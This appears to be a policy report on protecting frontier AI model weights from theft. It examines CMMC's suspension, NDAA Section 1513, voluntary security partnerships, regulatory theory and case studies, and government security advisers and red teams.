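On July 13, 2026, the Pentagon suspended every phase of CMMC after the first. Its announcement, the Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), blamed CMMC for "prohibitive compliance costs and bureaucratic burdens" that were driving innovative companies out of defense work. An accompanying memo told officials to remove outside and Pentagon-led assessments from existing solicitations and contracts, according to Cohen Seglias' *The Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II*.

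Contractors must still meet the NIST requirements, assess themselves, post their scores in a government database and affirm their compliance each year, as Fuentes, Nagel and colleagues (2026) of the law firm Holland & Knight explain. The Pentagon can also still assess selected companies itself. Even so, most contractors have returned to something like the arrangement that the inspector general had found inadequate.

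Cost was a problem for small companies. The federal Small Business Administration estimated that outside certification could cost a small firm as much as $593,800, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). That maximum is more than five times the Pentagon's figure for a typical cost.

There were also too few assessors. Poireault (2026) reported in *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors* that about 80,000 companies would have needed an outside assessment. In May, experts were already warning that the country had only around 100 assessment firms and needed thousands of assessors, according to Host (2026) in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*. With 100 firms, each would have had to assess about 800 companies every three years. GAO had warned in March that the Pentagon had no documented plan for a shortage,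 and that too many waivers could defeat the program's purpose.

Critics suspect that many contractors would have failed. Poireault quotes Dave Schroeder of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, who thought the suspension likely happened because too few companies would be ready in time. In a 2025 report by CyberSheath, only 1 percent of defense contractors felt fully prepared for an outside audit. CyberSheath sells compliance services, so it profits from such worries, and a company can feel unprepared and still pass. But Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps* also suggests that trouble meeting the existing standards was part of the reason for the suspension.

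A more substantial argument than cost, made by the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, is that an assessment every three years records a company's security on one day, while attackers keep changing their methods. Davies also said CMMC neglected factory-floor machinery, according to *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026). More than half of the respondents to the Pentagon's request for comments favored the pause. Assessment firms, which stood to lose business, asked how the Pentagon would now prove that contractors were following the rules, and Davies acknowledged that it had not yet worked that out.

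By late October the Pentagon's task force had outlined some short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, a security vendor's summary of the outlet's reporting, lists clearer labeling of sensitive information, credit for work done under other security programs and possibly a narrower restart of outside assessments. The Pentagon had not approved any of these steps. According to the same summary, companies often complained about software licenses, specialized systems and paperwork, and some objected to assessment fees. If those complaints reflect actual spending, much of the expense comes from duties that the suspension left in place.

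The episode suggests that contract rules may not be firm. Mitch and colleagues had pointed out that a regime built on government purchasing may have to keep its demands modest, because strict ones deter companies. That pressure could be stronger in frontier AI, where the military has few suppliers to choose from. A leading developer could easily afford a $117,768 assessment but might still turn down a contract that required it to rebuild its data centers or slow its research.

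### How the rules compare with a partnership

The table sets a typical voluntary partnership beside the contractor rules. The CMMC column describes the full program, including the assessments now suspended.

| | Voluntary partnership | NISP | DFARS clause | CMMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duty | The company agrees to take part | Work that needs classified information | A contract with the clause and covered information | A contract that names a CMMC level |
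| Who sets the standard | The parties, if there is one | The government, by regulation | NIST | NIST sets most requirements, and the Pentagon chooses the level |
| Who verifies | Often nobody, or testers within an agreed scope | DCSA | Mainly the company | The company, an outside firm or the Pentagon |
| Penalty | Usually none in law | Loss of clearance and classified work | Contract penalties, and damages for false claims | No contract award, and damages for false claims |
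| Exit | Usually at any time | Give up classified work, but keep protecting the secrets | Decline or finish the work, but remain liable for past claims | Decline or finish the work, but remain liable for past claims |
| Who pays | Depends on the agreement | The government pays for clearances, the company for most other security | The company, which may recover some costs through its prices | The company, which may recover some costs through its prices |
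| Who can see the results | Usually only the parties | The company and the government | The company and the government | The company, its assessor and the government |

A defense contractor accepts a defined standard when it takes the work, so someone may be able to show that it fell short, whereas a developer that does badly in a voluntary partnership may face nothing more than an official's disappointment.

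The contractor rules are no more transparent than voluntary partnerships. The public cannot look up a contractor's security score, and even a large contractor often has to ask its subcontractors for theirs. But government officials do have a record they can use when awarding the next contract. Under a partnership, whether officials get such a record depends on the terms.

### Extending the rules to AI

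Congress has told the Pentagon to bring AI under these rules. Section 1513 of the defense act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the department to create a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI it acquires. The standards in U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) cover the finished system and everything used to develop and run it, including source code, training data, model weights, and details of the model's methods and algorithms.

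This fills the gap left by the older rules. A developer's weights would need protection because they are part of a system the Pentagon uses, whether or not the company created them for the government. The duty would apply to any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts such AI under a contract "or other agreement" with the department, so it could cover a cloud provider holding the weights as well as the developer.

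The framework must give priority to the most capable systems, which are likely to interest the most capable attackers. Its strictest requirements must offer protection similar to that of national security systems, the government networks used for intelligence, military command and classified work. Congress did not use RAND's security levels, so this standard doesn't correspond exactly to any of them, but Congress clearly wanted more than the passwords and access controls of an ordinary office network.

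The law also gives the Pentagon reasons to make the rules less strict. Officials must weigh better security against slower AI development, tailor the rules to each company's role, and consult industry and academia. A developer could use the first requirement to argue against almost any measure that makes research less convenient. But if officials ignored the effect on development, leading developers might keep their best models away from the military, and the rules would not protect those models.

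Even a strict version of the rules would leave out some valuable assets. It would not cover an unreleased model that a developer uses only for its own research, because the Pentagon has not acquired that model, although it might cover methods the model shares with an acquired one. It is also unclear whether paying to query a model on the company's servers counts as acquiring it. If it doesn't, a developer could sell a lot of AI to the military without the rules applying to its model weights.

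*CMMC for AI?* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, points out that Section 1513 sets no deadline for finishing the framework. The section requires only a status update to Congress, due on June 16, 2026. By early December, there was no public sign that the Pentagon had completed the framework or changed its contract rules to enforce one. The update goes to congressional committees and may never become public, so work could be further along than it appears.

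The suspension of CMMC makes the AI framework harder to build. Congress told the Pentagon to build the framework onto existing programs, including CMMC, as far as feasible. Less than a month after the status update was due, the department halted the part of CMMC that would have required outside checks of contractors' security. Freshfields expects the Pentagon to keep CMMC and extend it to AI, with False Claims Act cases to follow. That could still happen, but CMMC took almost six years to get from an act of Congress into contracts, and AI developers may train several generations of models in that time.

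Related provisions may produce something sooner. Section 1512 gave the Pentagon 180 days to write a security policy for the AI it uses and called for a review by August 31, 2026. The review should identify gaps and recommend any new powers the department needs, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. Section 6601 directs the NSA to write guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by foreign states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Developers could use that guidance whether or not they sell to the military, but the guidance alone would not require them to. For now, individual contracts may contain terms on protecting weights, but no general Pentagon rule is known to require such terms.

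## Why would a company accept security duties it could refuse?

Companies often accept duties they could refuse because they expect something worse if they don't. Some also want the good name of joining a respected program, and some managers think the duties are right. Researchers have studied these motives in chemical plants, coal mines and nursing homes. Their work helps predict which frontier AI developers would join a security partnership and whether they would keep their promises.

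### The threat of a mandate

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf described how parties negotiate in the shadow of hierarchy, knowing that the state can impose a solution if they fail to agree. *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Héritier and Eckert, 2008) applied this idea to self-regulation by European industry. The paper starts from the observation, which also fits AI, that officials increasingly rely on companies in technically complex areas because the companies have more expertise. Officials can still legislate, though, and a company that expects them to may prefer to write the rules itself.

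A simple example shows how strong the threat has to be. Suppose hardening would cost a company 50 (in millions of dollars, say), while a mandate would cost it 200 because the law would be stricter and bring inspections and paperwork. Let *p* be the chance of a mandate if the company does nothing, and *q* the chance if it volunteers. Doing nothing has an expected cost of 200*p*, and volunteering has an expected cost of 50 + 200*q*. Volunteering is cheaper when

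50 + 200*q* < 200*p*, which means *p* − *q* > 0.25.

Suppose volunteering costs a company 50 units and a mandate would cost it 200. The company volunteers only if doing so lowers the chance of a mandate by more than 25 percentage points. A drop from 60 percent to 30 percent saves it an expected 60 units, which is more than volunteering costs. A drop from 60 percent to 40 percent saves an expected 40, which is less.

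The example ignores any benefit the company would get from being better protected against theft. It also assumes that early security work would not reduce the cost of a later mandate. If the company could count its 50 toward the 200, a smaller drop in the chance of a mandate would be enough. Starting from a 40 percent chance, it would volunteer if doing so brought the chance below 20 percent.

In the basic example, the threat of a mandate can fail to persuade a company to volunteer because it is too weak or too certain. If the chance of a mandate is below 25 percent, even removing it completely isn't worth the 50 that volunteering costs. If Congress will pass the law whatever the company does, the company gains nothing by volunteering. The company has to believe both that the threat is serious and that volunteering can reduce it.

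Even a credible threat of legislation may not be enough to make self-regulation work. Meyer studied an attempt at self-regulation in intermodal transport, which moves freight by a combination of ship, rail and road. The industry found the European Commission's threat to legislate very credible, and EU institutions had a fair amount of control over the private negotiations. In theory, these conditions should have made the attempt succeed, but it did not produce the result the Commission wanted.

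### One company among many

A threat against a whole industry may not persuade any single company to act. Suppose 100 similar companies face the mandate in the example, and it would become 60 percentage points less likely if they all hardened their systems. Each would pay 50 and save an expected 120, so all would gain. But if each company contributes equally to the reduction, one company's hardening lowers the chance by only 0.6 points, which saves it an expected 1.2 for the 50 it spends. Each would rather let the other 99 pay, so none volunteers. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, attributes this kind of free riding to how costs are shared, since an industry's failure to regulate itself often hurts the industry as a whole more than the companies at fault.

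Having fewer companies helps only somewhat. With six companies and the same assumptions, each lowers the chance by 10 points. That is worth 20, which is still less than 50.

The result changes if lawmakers would act whenever even one leading company stayed out. Once five of the six have joined, the last one decides whether the chance that they act falls by the full 60 points, so joining is worth 120 to it. Every company is in this position if it expects the other five to join. If it expects any of them to refuse, it will refuse too, because spending its own 50 would achieve nothing. The group could therefore end up with all six companies joining or none. A joint signing, like that of the White House Accord, gives each company some assurance that the others will join.

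Lawmakers might well react this way in frontier AI. A spy can get a leading model by stealing from just one leading developer, so a single company that refused could undo much of the protection the others had paid for. In an industry with thousands of companies, one small firm's refusal would probably go unnoticed.

Some companies also have enough at stake to act alone. The economist Mancur Olson argued that in a small group, one or two members may value a shared benefit so much that they will pay more than their share of the cost. For example, if a mandate would cost a developer 1,000, and hardening its systems would make the mandate 10 percentage points less likely, the developer's expected gain is 100. It would therefore spend 50 on hardening even if its rivals spent nothing.

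### Reputation as a club benefit

Avoiding a mandate benefits every company in the industry, including those that did nothing to help. The political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash compare voluntary programs to clubs because they can reserve a benefit for their members. Companies that meet the program's standards share a reputation that outsiders can't use. A company that stays out avoids the expense of meeting the standards but doesn't get this benefit, so free riding is less attractive.

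Joining a respected security program could help an AI developer win customers. A bank might prefer a developer that belongs to one, because the bank can't inspect the developer's defenses itself and has to rely on the program's reputation. Membership is useful evidence only if it is hard to get or keep without good security. But strict standards also discourage companies from joining, so the organizers have to choose between attracting more members and demanding better security.

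Members may also be tempted to enjoy the reputation without doing the work. Potoski and Prakash therefore focus on whether a club audits its members, publishes the results and punishes those that cheat. A secret partnership would struggle to offer this reputational benefit, since customers can't reward a company for meeting standards they have never seen.

### What happened in the chemical industry

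The US chemical industry tried a large voluntary program without penalties. In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. In 1989, the main US trade association launched Responsible Care and required all its members to adopt it. The program had more than 100 management practices covering pollution, safety and relations with local communities, but each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress every year. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the program, but it had never done so by the time of the first major study.

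That study, King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987, before the program began, through 1996, its seventh year. About 130 of the companies were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Members tended to be large and owned roughly a third of the facilities.

King and Lenox used the emissions data that facilities must report to the Environmental Protection Agency, weighting each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity. They estimated how much pollution to expect from each facility given its size and branch of the industry, and measured how far it was above or below that estimate. They then compared how quickly members and nonmembers improved from year to year.

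No statistical model showed that members improved faster than nonmembers. In the simpler models, members improved more slowly. In a stricter model, which compared each company or facility with itself over time, the difference was not statistically significant. That model was a weak test of the program because it relied only on data from companies that joined or left during the period.

Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half. Nonmembers began improving faster after 1990, while members continued at about their old pace. Someone who looked only at the members' falling emissions could have credited the program with progress that was happening anyway.

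The study also found that members were more likely to be well known and polluted more than similar companies in the same industry. King and Lenox suggest that a voluntary program can act as a smoke screen by making good and bad companies look alike to outsiders. The same could happen in AI security, where a famous developer with weak defenses would have a lot to gain from joining a program that never checked those defenses.

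These findings are limited because the models explained only a small part of the variation in companies' progress, and members may have appeared to pollute more because they reported their emissions more carefully. The program also covered more than pollution. Between 1988 and 2001, members' plants released an estimated 15.9 percent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants, but they had fewer accidents. The estimated reduction was about three accidents a year per 100 plants by one method and less than one by another.

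A likely explanation for the difference is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms other people. The theft of model weights is between the two, because the developer loses a valuable asset but much of the damage to national security would fall on others. A developer left to itself may therefore protect its weights well enough for its own purposes but not for the country's.

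The industry eventually changed Responsible Care. In 2002, Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* quoted a defender of the program who said that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security program included outside verification. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King's later account, says that the industry initially resisted the findings but later added outside checks and a way to discipline members. King saw signs of improvement, since members had become more likely to have environmental management systems that were reducing toxic waste.

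Two later studies of outside certification, which became mandatory for members in 2005, were less encouraging. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 to compare members' plants with others before and after the change, and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents.

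Those results give reason to doubt that an auditor can fix a voluntary program, though certification may have had a modest effect that was hard to detect. An auditor can confirm that a company has a security policy and a committee to oversee it without learning whether a skilled intruder could break in.

### Persuasion backed by penalties

*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) argues that a regulator should begin with persuasion and keep penalties in reserve, although Responsible Care might suggest simply punishing more. The argument draws partly on the political scientist John Scholz's model of enforcement as a repeated game, in which a company wants to keep its costs down and a regulator wants compliance. The invented payoffs below show how the game works from the company's side.

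| | Regulator is cooperative | Regulator is punitive |
|---|---|---|
| Company complies | 3 | 0 |
| Company evades | 5 | 1 |

If the company and the regulator meet only once, the company does better by evading, whatever the regulator does. But suppose they meet every year and the regulator plays tit for tat, starting out cooperative and then copying the company's last move. A company that evades this year gets 5. Next year the regulator is punitive, and the company gets 0 while it complies to regain the regulator's cooperation. Two years of compliance would have brought it 6. If another meeting is not certain, complying is still better as long as the chance of one is greater than two in three.

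The regulator has a similar reason to cooperate, because persuading a willing company is much cheaper than taking it to court. Each side therefore does best by cooperating until the other stops. A developer that expected the next administration to abandon the partnership would have less reason to cooperate now.

Braithwaite's fieldwork suggested that companies care about more than money. He saw nursing homes make expensive improvements where the law was never enforced, often because the staff agreed that residents needed them. If an inspector treats such people as criminals, they may become resentful and do only what the rules demand. But less scrupulous companies will exploit an inspector who never punishes anyone. Ayres and Braithwaite cite an estimate from US price controls during the Second World War that 20 percent of firms would obey any rule and 5 percent would try to evade it. The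 other 75 percent would probably comply, but only if the 5 percent faced a credible threat of punishment.

They advise regulators to use an enforcement pyramid. Most cases stay at the bottom, where officials try to persuade. If that fails, officials send a warning letter, then impose a fine, then prosecute. Above that they can suspend a company's license, and at the top they can revoke it. The steps in between are necessary because a regulator that can only shut a company down won't do so over a minor violation, and a company that knows this can safely ignore the regulator. A company can also benefit from stalling if the penalty for delay never rises.

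A second pyramid applies to whole industries. The government first lets an industry regulate itself, and moves toward detailed commands and automatic punishment only if the industry abuses that freedom.

Enforced self-regulation, as Ayres and Braithwaite call it, is one step up from self-regulation. Each company writes its own rules, and a public agency approves them and can punish the company for breaking them. The company's compliance staff do most of the inspecting, but they must tell the agency if managers overrule them. This is a form of co-regulation, in which industry writes or runs the rules and a public authority approves or enforces them.

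AI developers have different data centers and ways of working, so a security rule written for all of them could be vague or quickly out of date. Under a voluntary partnership, a company could replace an old defense with a better one without waiting for the government to rewrite a regulation. The agency would still need enough expertise to tell whether a company's proposed rules were strict or merely convenient.

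The evidence that the pyramid works is limited. In a survey of 96 Australian agencies, Braithwaite and his colleagues found a group that almost never used its enormous powers, but they couldn't tell from the data whether those agencies achieved more than others. Braithwaite has since listed several publications that he considers evidence of success, including a 2016 review of research on deterring corporate crime, though he is assessing his own theory.

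### The EU's code of practice

The European Union has built something close to enforced self-regulation for frontier AI. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a chapter on safety and security that covers the theft of model weights. Companies can decline to sign the code, but the EU's AI Act still requires adequate cybersecurity for any model with "systemic risk" on the EU market. The Act presumes a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the top threshold in RAND's hypothetical US statute.

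A company that signs the code agrees to write a safety and security framework and give it to the AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees these models. It must name the attackers it intends to stop, including at least insiders and outside groups not working for a state. It then adopts the measures in the code's appendix or others that achieve the same objectives. The code exempts a model if anyone can already download a more capable one for free, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

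The code's minimum set of attackers roughly matches RAND's SL3. A signatory must also consider other attackers it expects, which for a leading developer should include foreign intelligence services. But the code leaves the company to judge much of this, and it does not require SL4 or SL5 by name.

Unlike in the mandate example, the mandate here already exists, so signing can't make it less likely. A signatory instead gets an easier way to show that it complies. A company that doesn't sign must demonstrate adequate security by some other means, and the Commission has warned that non-signatories may face more requests for information. If security costs 50 either way, the company only has to compare the burden of following the code with the burden of making its own case.

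Most leading Western developers found the code acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty and measures that it said went beyond the Act, but it still had to meet the Act's requirements.

The Act also lets the Commission ask a company for documents, evaluate its model and request changes. If those steps fail, the Commission can restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the European market. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the start of these enforcement powers, a year after the duties took effect, so the AI Office has had little time to show how it will use them.

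### Capture, weak threats and missing penalties

Friendly relations between a regulator and a company can turn into capture, in which the regulator begins to serve the company's interests. Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge that the conditions that allow cooperation also make capture more likely. They propose bringing in a third party, such as a union or a citizens' group, to watch both sides. This would be difficult in AI security, where developers and intelligence agencies both have good reasons to keep the details secret.

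The threat of a mandate may not push a company to volunteer if the mandate would hurt its rivals more than the company itself. The US executive order of June 2026 shows how this could happen. It told agencies to design the testing framework with AI developers and, as an essay in Just Security points out, mentioned no other group. The essay argues that leading companies may welcome such an arrangement because it lets them share in the government's authority and puts smaller competitors at a disadvantage. It also cites an OpenAI executive who told Politico that the company planned to push for mandatory evaluations.

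Threats can also be too weak. If a developer thinks the White House Accord has a one in ten chance of becoming law, removing that risk entirely would be worth only 20 in the earlier example. The threat would also have to concern the protection of model weights, which US pressure on developers has so far largely not addressed.

Tit for tat is weaker when the harm is a theft. A regulator can punish a polluter this year and hope for cleaner air next year, but it can't get stolen weights back from a foreign government. It has to find and respond to poor defenses before anyone exploits them. Under a partnership without inspections, it may not know that the company has stopped cooperating until the weights have been stolen.

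Some regulators have no credible way to escalate. CAISI can only test models and advise their developers. The export controls that the government used against Anthropic are close to the single drastic penalty that Ayres and Braithwaite warned about. Even the legal power to escalate may not be enough. *Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement* (2019) proposes that tit-for-tat is more likely to work when regulators have the capacity to bring the law into line with what the people they regulate consider right. An agency with a few overworked specialists would struggle to do that, whatever its legal powers.

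King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear power industry's program, which the political scientist Joseph Rees judged highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission backed the industry's own institute, acting as what Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice gave the commission its private assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. Nuclear power also had few companies and limited competition. Frontier AI has few companies too, but they compete fiercely, and no US regulator has clear authority to stop one from operating on the grounds that its model weights are easy to steal.

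## What can government security advisers and testers do for a company?

A government can offer to examine a company's security even when it cannot order the company to improve it. In the United States, CISA visits the owners of critical infrastructure such as dams and water systems, and the NSA offers testing and advice to defense contractors. The main services are free, and the company decides what to do about the findings.

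### From the first visit to the follow-up

CISA's Protective Security Advisors are local staff who deal mainly with physical security. On a first visit, described in CISA's *Assist Visits*, an adviser tells the people who run a site why the site matters and what help they can get. The adviser can also walk through the site and suggest improvements, which CISA says takes only a few hours.

An owner who wants a closer look can request a survey. CISA's *Infrastructure Survey Tool* (2023) lists what the adviser examines, including guards, protective measures, security management and the site's dependence on outside services. The information collected in the survey can qualify for legal protection against public disclosure.

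GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2012) describes the later steps as they were before CISA existed, when another part of the Department of Homeland Security ran the program. Advisers had 30 days to deliver a "dashboard" that compared the site with similar ones. They were to return 180 days after the survey to ask what the owner had improved. The department also offered vulnerability assessments, with results due in 60 days and a follow-up after a year.

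These visits could help an AI developer keep intruders out of a data center, but they would not test most of the measures in RAND's security levels. CISA's cybersecurity advisers can also arrange scans of a company's internet-facing systems, though a leading developer can run such scans itself.

Britain's National Protective Security Authority, part of the domestic security service MI5, advises businesses on physical security and on risks from their own staff. The National Cyber Security Centre advises them on computer networks. Together they publish guidance for young technology companies on protecting their work from hostile states. The authority cannot compel a company to follow its advice, but its position within MI5 gives it access to intelligence about foreign spies.

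### Did the visits lead to improvements?

The US department carried out 2,195 surveys and 655 vulnerability assessments in fiscal years 2009 through 2011. Between January and September 2011, advisers followed up with the owners of 610 surveyed sites. GAO reports that 126 of these owners, or 21 percent, had completed an improvement, and that 102 of them, about one in six of all the owners contacted, credited the survey. The owners of 250 sites had improvements planned or under way, though the data did not show whether the survey had prompted them.

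Owners reported these numbers themselves, and an "improvement" could be as modest as joining a working group. The department could not tell how much safer the sites had become. Advisers had completed the 180-day follow-up at only 208 of the 522 sites that were due one. But six months is a short time to plan and pay for major work, and six of the ten site representatives GAO contacted said a follow-up at that point would capture only the most basic changes. The department's own 2013 analysis found similar results, with 26 percent of survey participants and 23 percent of assessment participants reporting a completed improvement.

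Slow delivery made the advice less useful. In fiscal year 2011, the department missed its deadline for 60 percent of surveys and 84 percent of assessments. One site had waited ten months for a dashboard, and its representative did not know one was coming. After the department moved delivery online, overdue results fell from 258 in July 2012 to zero by September 2014.

The advisers also had trouble showing that they were reaching the most important sites. Partly because the records were inconsistent, GAO could firmly match only 135 of the 2,195 surveys to the department's list of high-priority sites, with another 106 possible matches. Some owners had declined the surveys. Advisers said these owners often already faced regulation, doubted that the department would protect their information, or feared liability if a survey identified a weakness. There are so few frontier AI developers that the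 government could easily approach them all, but they could refuse for the same reasons.

GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2014) examined whether assessments overlapped. It compared ten methods that the department used or required. The methods consistently covered some subjects, such as perimeter security, but four left out cybersecurity, according to a summary by The IT Law Wiki. The department's records were too inconsistent to show how often different teams' assessments had overlapped, but owners complained of fatigue from repeated assessments.

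By 2016 the department's offices had agreed on six common areas to assess and a standard way to identify each site. A later project cataloged 50 assessment methods across the federal government. GAO had also asked for government-wide guidance, but the effort had produced only a draft paper by 2020, so GAO eventually closed the request as "not implemented". An AI developer could face the same problem if CISA, the NSA and the Pentagon each sent a team with its own questions.

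### Simulated attacks

An adviser can see whether a company has a defense, but to find out whether it works, the company needs a red team, testers who attack its systems as a real intruder would. In one exercise described by Mitch and colleagues, CISA's red team spent about eight months attacking a federal civilian agency the way a sophisticated state would. The team broke into the network and looked for ways into other systems from there. Private tests typically last two or three months, so they can miss weaknesses that a more patient attacker would find.

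The testers then give the organization a list of repairs in order of priority. They can also warn others without naming the organization they tested. In October 2023, the NSA and CISA published a list of common weaknesses their teams had found in large organizations.

The most useful exercise for an AI developer would be to have testers try to access its model weights and copy them out. RAND's security levels call for such attempts, but Mitch and colleagues found no detailed standard for conducting them.

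The NSA already does some of this work. In 2023 it set up an AI Security Center within its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which shares threat intelligence, tests networks and publishes guidance. Its services are free to defense contractors, so a developer with a Pentagon contract may qualify. Mitch and colleagues recommend extending free red-team tests to frontier developers in the United States.

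Developers may not want government testers, since many already have their own red teams or hire private ones. Letting government hackers into the network could also expose trade secrets and private data, interrupt work and lead to more government scrutiny. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with a "purple team", in which the testers work openly with the company's defenders, who can watch each technique and adjust their alarms. This is less realistic than a surprise attack, but a company may find it easier to accept.

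### What only a government can add

A company can buy much of this expertise, but not current classified intelligence. Some military red teams use that intelligence to imitate the methods of particular states, including methods that private testers may not know about. Government teams also have experience with isolated networks of the kind SL5 calls for. As AI models get better at finding software flaws, hacking skill may become easier to obtain, which may make knowledge of the attackers the more valuable part of the government's help.

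The government can also check employees against records that a company cannot see. Mitch and colleagues outline three ways to do this for AI developers:

- DCSA, the agency that handles clearances for defense contractors, could grant full security clearances to researchers in sensitive jobs. It would then keep checking criminal, financial and terrorism records, but only US citizens would be eligible.
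- DCSA could run a narrower check, for example for ties to foreign intelligence, and let the company decide what to do with the result. This could include foreign nationals but would need new legal authority.
- The company could submit names to an agency and receive a simple pass or fail.

The pass-or-fail check has precedents. The government once screened workers at high-risk chemical plants against a terrorism watchlist and identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism. It also vets port workers. But a terrorism watchlist is a poor way to identify people who might sell model weights, and even a thorough check can miss an employee whom a foreign intelligence service recruits later. Checks based on old or incomplete records can also flag innocent people. Developers rely heavily on foreign-born researchers, so they could lose some of their best staff if vetting is strict.

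### RAND's options for AI developers

Mitch and colleagues propose several ways for the government to provide this help. Most of these already exist in part, but often for other industries.

| Option | How it would work | Closest existing arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Single liaison agency | One agency handles security matters with all developers | Several agencies share AI security work under the June 2026 order |
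| Cleared staff | Vetted employees read classified reports in secure rooms | Google and Microsoft already take part in classified sharing |
| Declassified summaries | Agencies remove secret sources and share the warning | Public advisories, such as the September 2026 warning about distillation |
| AI information-sharing center | Developers exchange reports of attacks and flaws | A White House proposal from July 2025, and sharing through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group |
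| Red-team help | Government testers attack a developer's systems | NSA tests for defense contractors, and CISA tests for public and private organizations |
| Employment screening | An agency checks staff in sensitive jobs | Checks on port workers |

The liaison agency would connect several of these options. Suppose an intelligence agency learns that hackers are sending fake emails to AI researchers. It writes a "tearline", a version of its report without the secret sources, and the liaison agency passes this to the developers. Their security teams search for signs of the attack and report back, even if they find nothing. The liaison agency removes the companies' names and sends the results to the intelligence agencies, then gives more detail to any company that found something.

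CAISI, CISA and the NSA are candidates for the liaison role. CAISI already works with developers, but Mitch and colleagues think CISA or the NSA may be better suited to intelligence-based work.

More information from the government would not necessarily help companies. Mitch and colleagues report that what it shares is sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on, and that companies find the number of agencies confusing. Their evidence is thin, since they cite one interview with an industry expert and a 2015 congressional study. But the expert's more specific complaint is plausible. The expert says agencies share too many technical details that companies can get elsewhere, such as signs of a particular attack, and too few assessments that would help executives make decisions. A developer deciding whether to pay for SL4 defenses needs to know how seriously a foreign state is pursuing its models,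 which a list of suspicious internet addresses would not show.

Public accounts of the government's agreements with AI developers describe people who test models, but don't mention government advisers stationed inside a company to work on its defenses. Unpublished terms could provide for such advisers. Developers have hired former intelligence staff who may have similar skills, but they work for the company.

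### CISA's lost staff

CISA would struggle to take on much new work. By mid-2025, nearly 1,000 people, about a third of its staff, had left or stopped active work, according to press reports cited in a letter from Democratic members of Congress asking GAO to investigate (Office of Rep. Walkinshaw, 2026). Mitch and colleagues note that the cuts included members of the red team.

The administration has since started rebuilding the agency, but its plans conflict. In March 2026 the acting director planned to hire more than 300 people, and in June the homeland security secretary pledged to rehire 600, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Statement on Secretary Mullin’s Pledge* (2026). The administration's proposed 2027 budget would eliminate nearly 900 more positions. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance,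 agency chief says* that about 250 prospective employees were waiting for clearance by September, and that regional staff were among the hiring priorities.

These figures cover the whole agency, so they do not show how many Protective Security Advisors remain. New advisers may also know less about any one industry. Geller reported in *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers* (2026) that the agency wanted people with broad knowledge because its resources were limited. Hiring generalists makes sense for an agency that covers everything from dams to elections, but they may not know how an AI developer stores and uses its weights. In November the president's nominee to lead CISA gave senators only high-level answers about restoring the agency, according to Geller's *Trump’s CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities*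 (2026).

### Guests and inspectors

Even a well-staffed advisory service depends on the company's goodwill. A Protective Security Advisor can recommend a repair but cannot order it, and the owner can decline another visit. Officials told GAO that they avoided promoting the surveys too forcefully because they feared damaging relationships with owners. An adviser who wants to be invited back may also be tempted to soften bad news.

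Government advisers face a serious conflict if they discover something that other officials need to know. Suppose a government tester finds that foreign hackers are inside an AI developer's network, or that the company has misled the Pentagon about its security. The tester may have a duty to report it, while the company may have expected confidentiality. Reporting it could make other developers refuse help, but staying silent could leave the developer's model weights exposed. Mitch and colleagues recommend that the two sides agree before a test on its scope and on who may see the findings. The agreement would need to cover evidence of a crime or a break-in as well as ordinary weaknesses.

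The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations full-time resident inspectors at operating US nuclear power plants. Its rules require the owner to give inspectors office space and immediate access, much like that of regular employees. The inspectors mainly monitor safety, while specialist teams test security with mock attacks at least once every three years.

A resident inspector cannot personally shut down a reactor. But the inspector reports to a commission that can fine the owner or order a shutdown, so the owner has good reason to fix a problem when the inspector first raises it. Everyone at the plant also knows that the inspector will report any findings. That may make some employees less candid, but it avoids confusion about whom the inspector works for. The commission limits how long an inspector may stay at one plant to reduce the risk of capture.

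An AI developer does not need a federal license to train a model, so the government cannot use a license to require a resident inspector in its offices, as it can at a nuclear plant. The developer could invite a resident adviser and offer the same access a nuclear inspector has. Unless a contract said otherwise, it could also withdraw that access if the adviser found something embarrassing.

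## Can public money pay for security the company would not buy?

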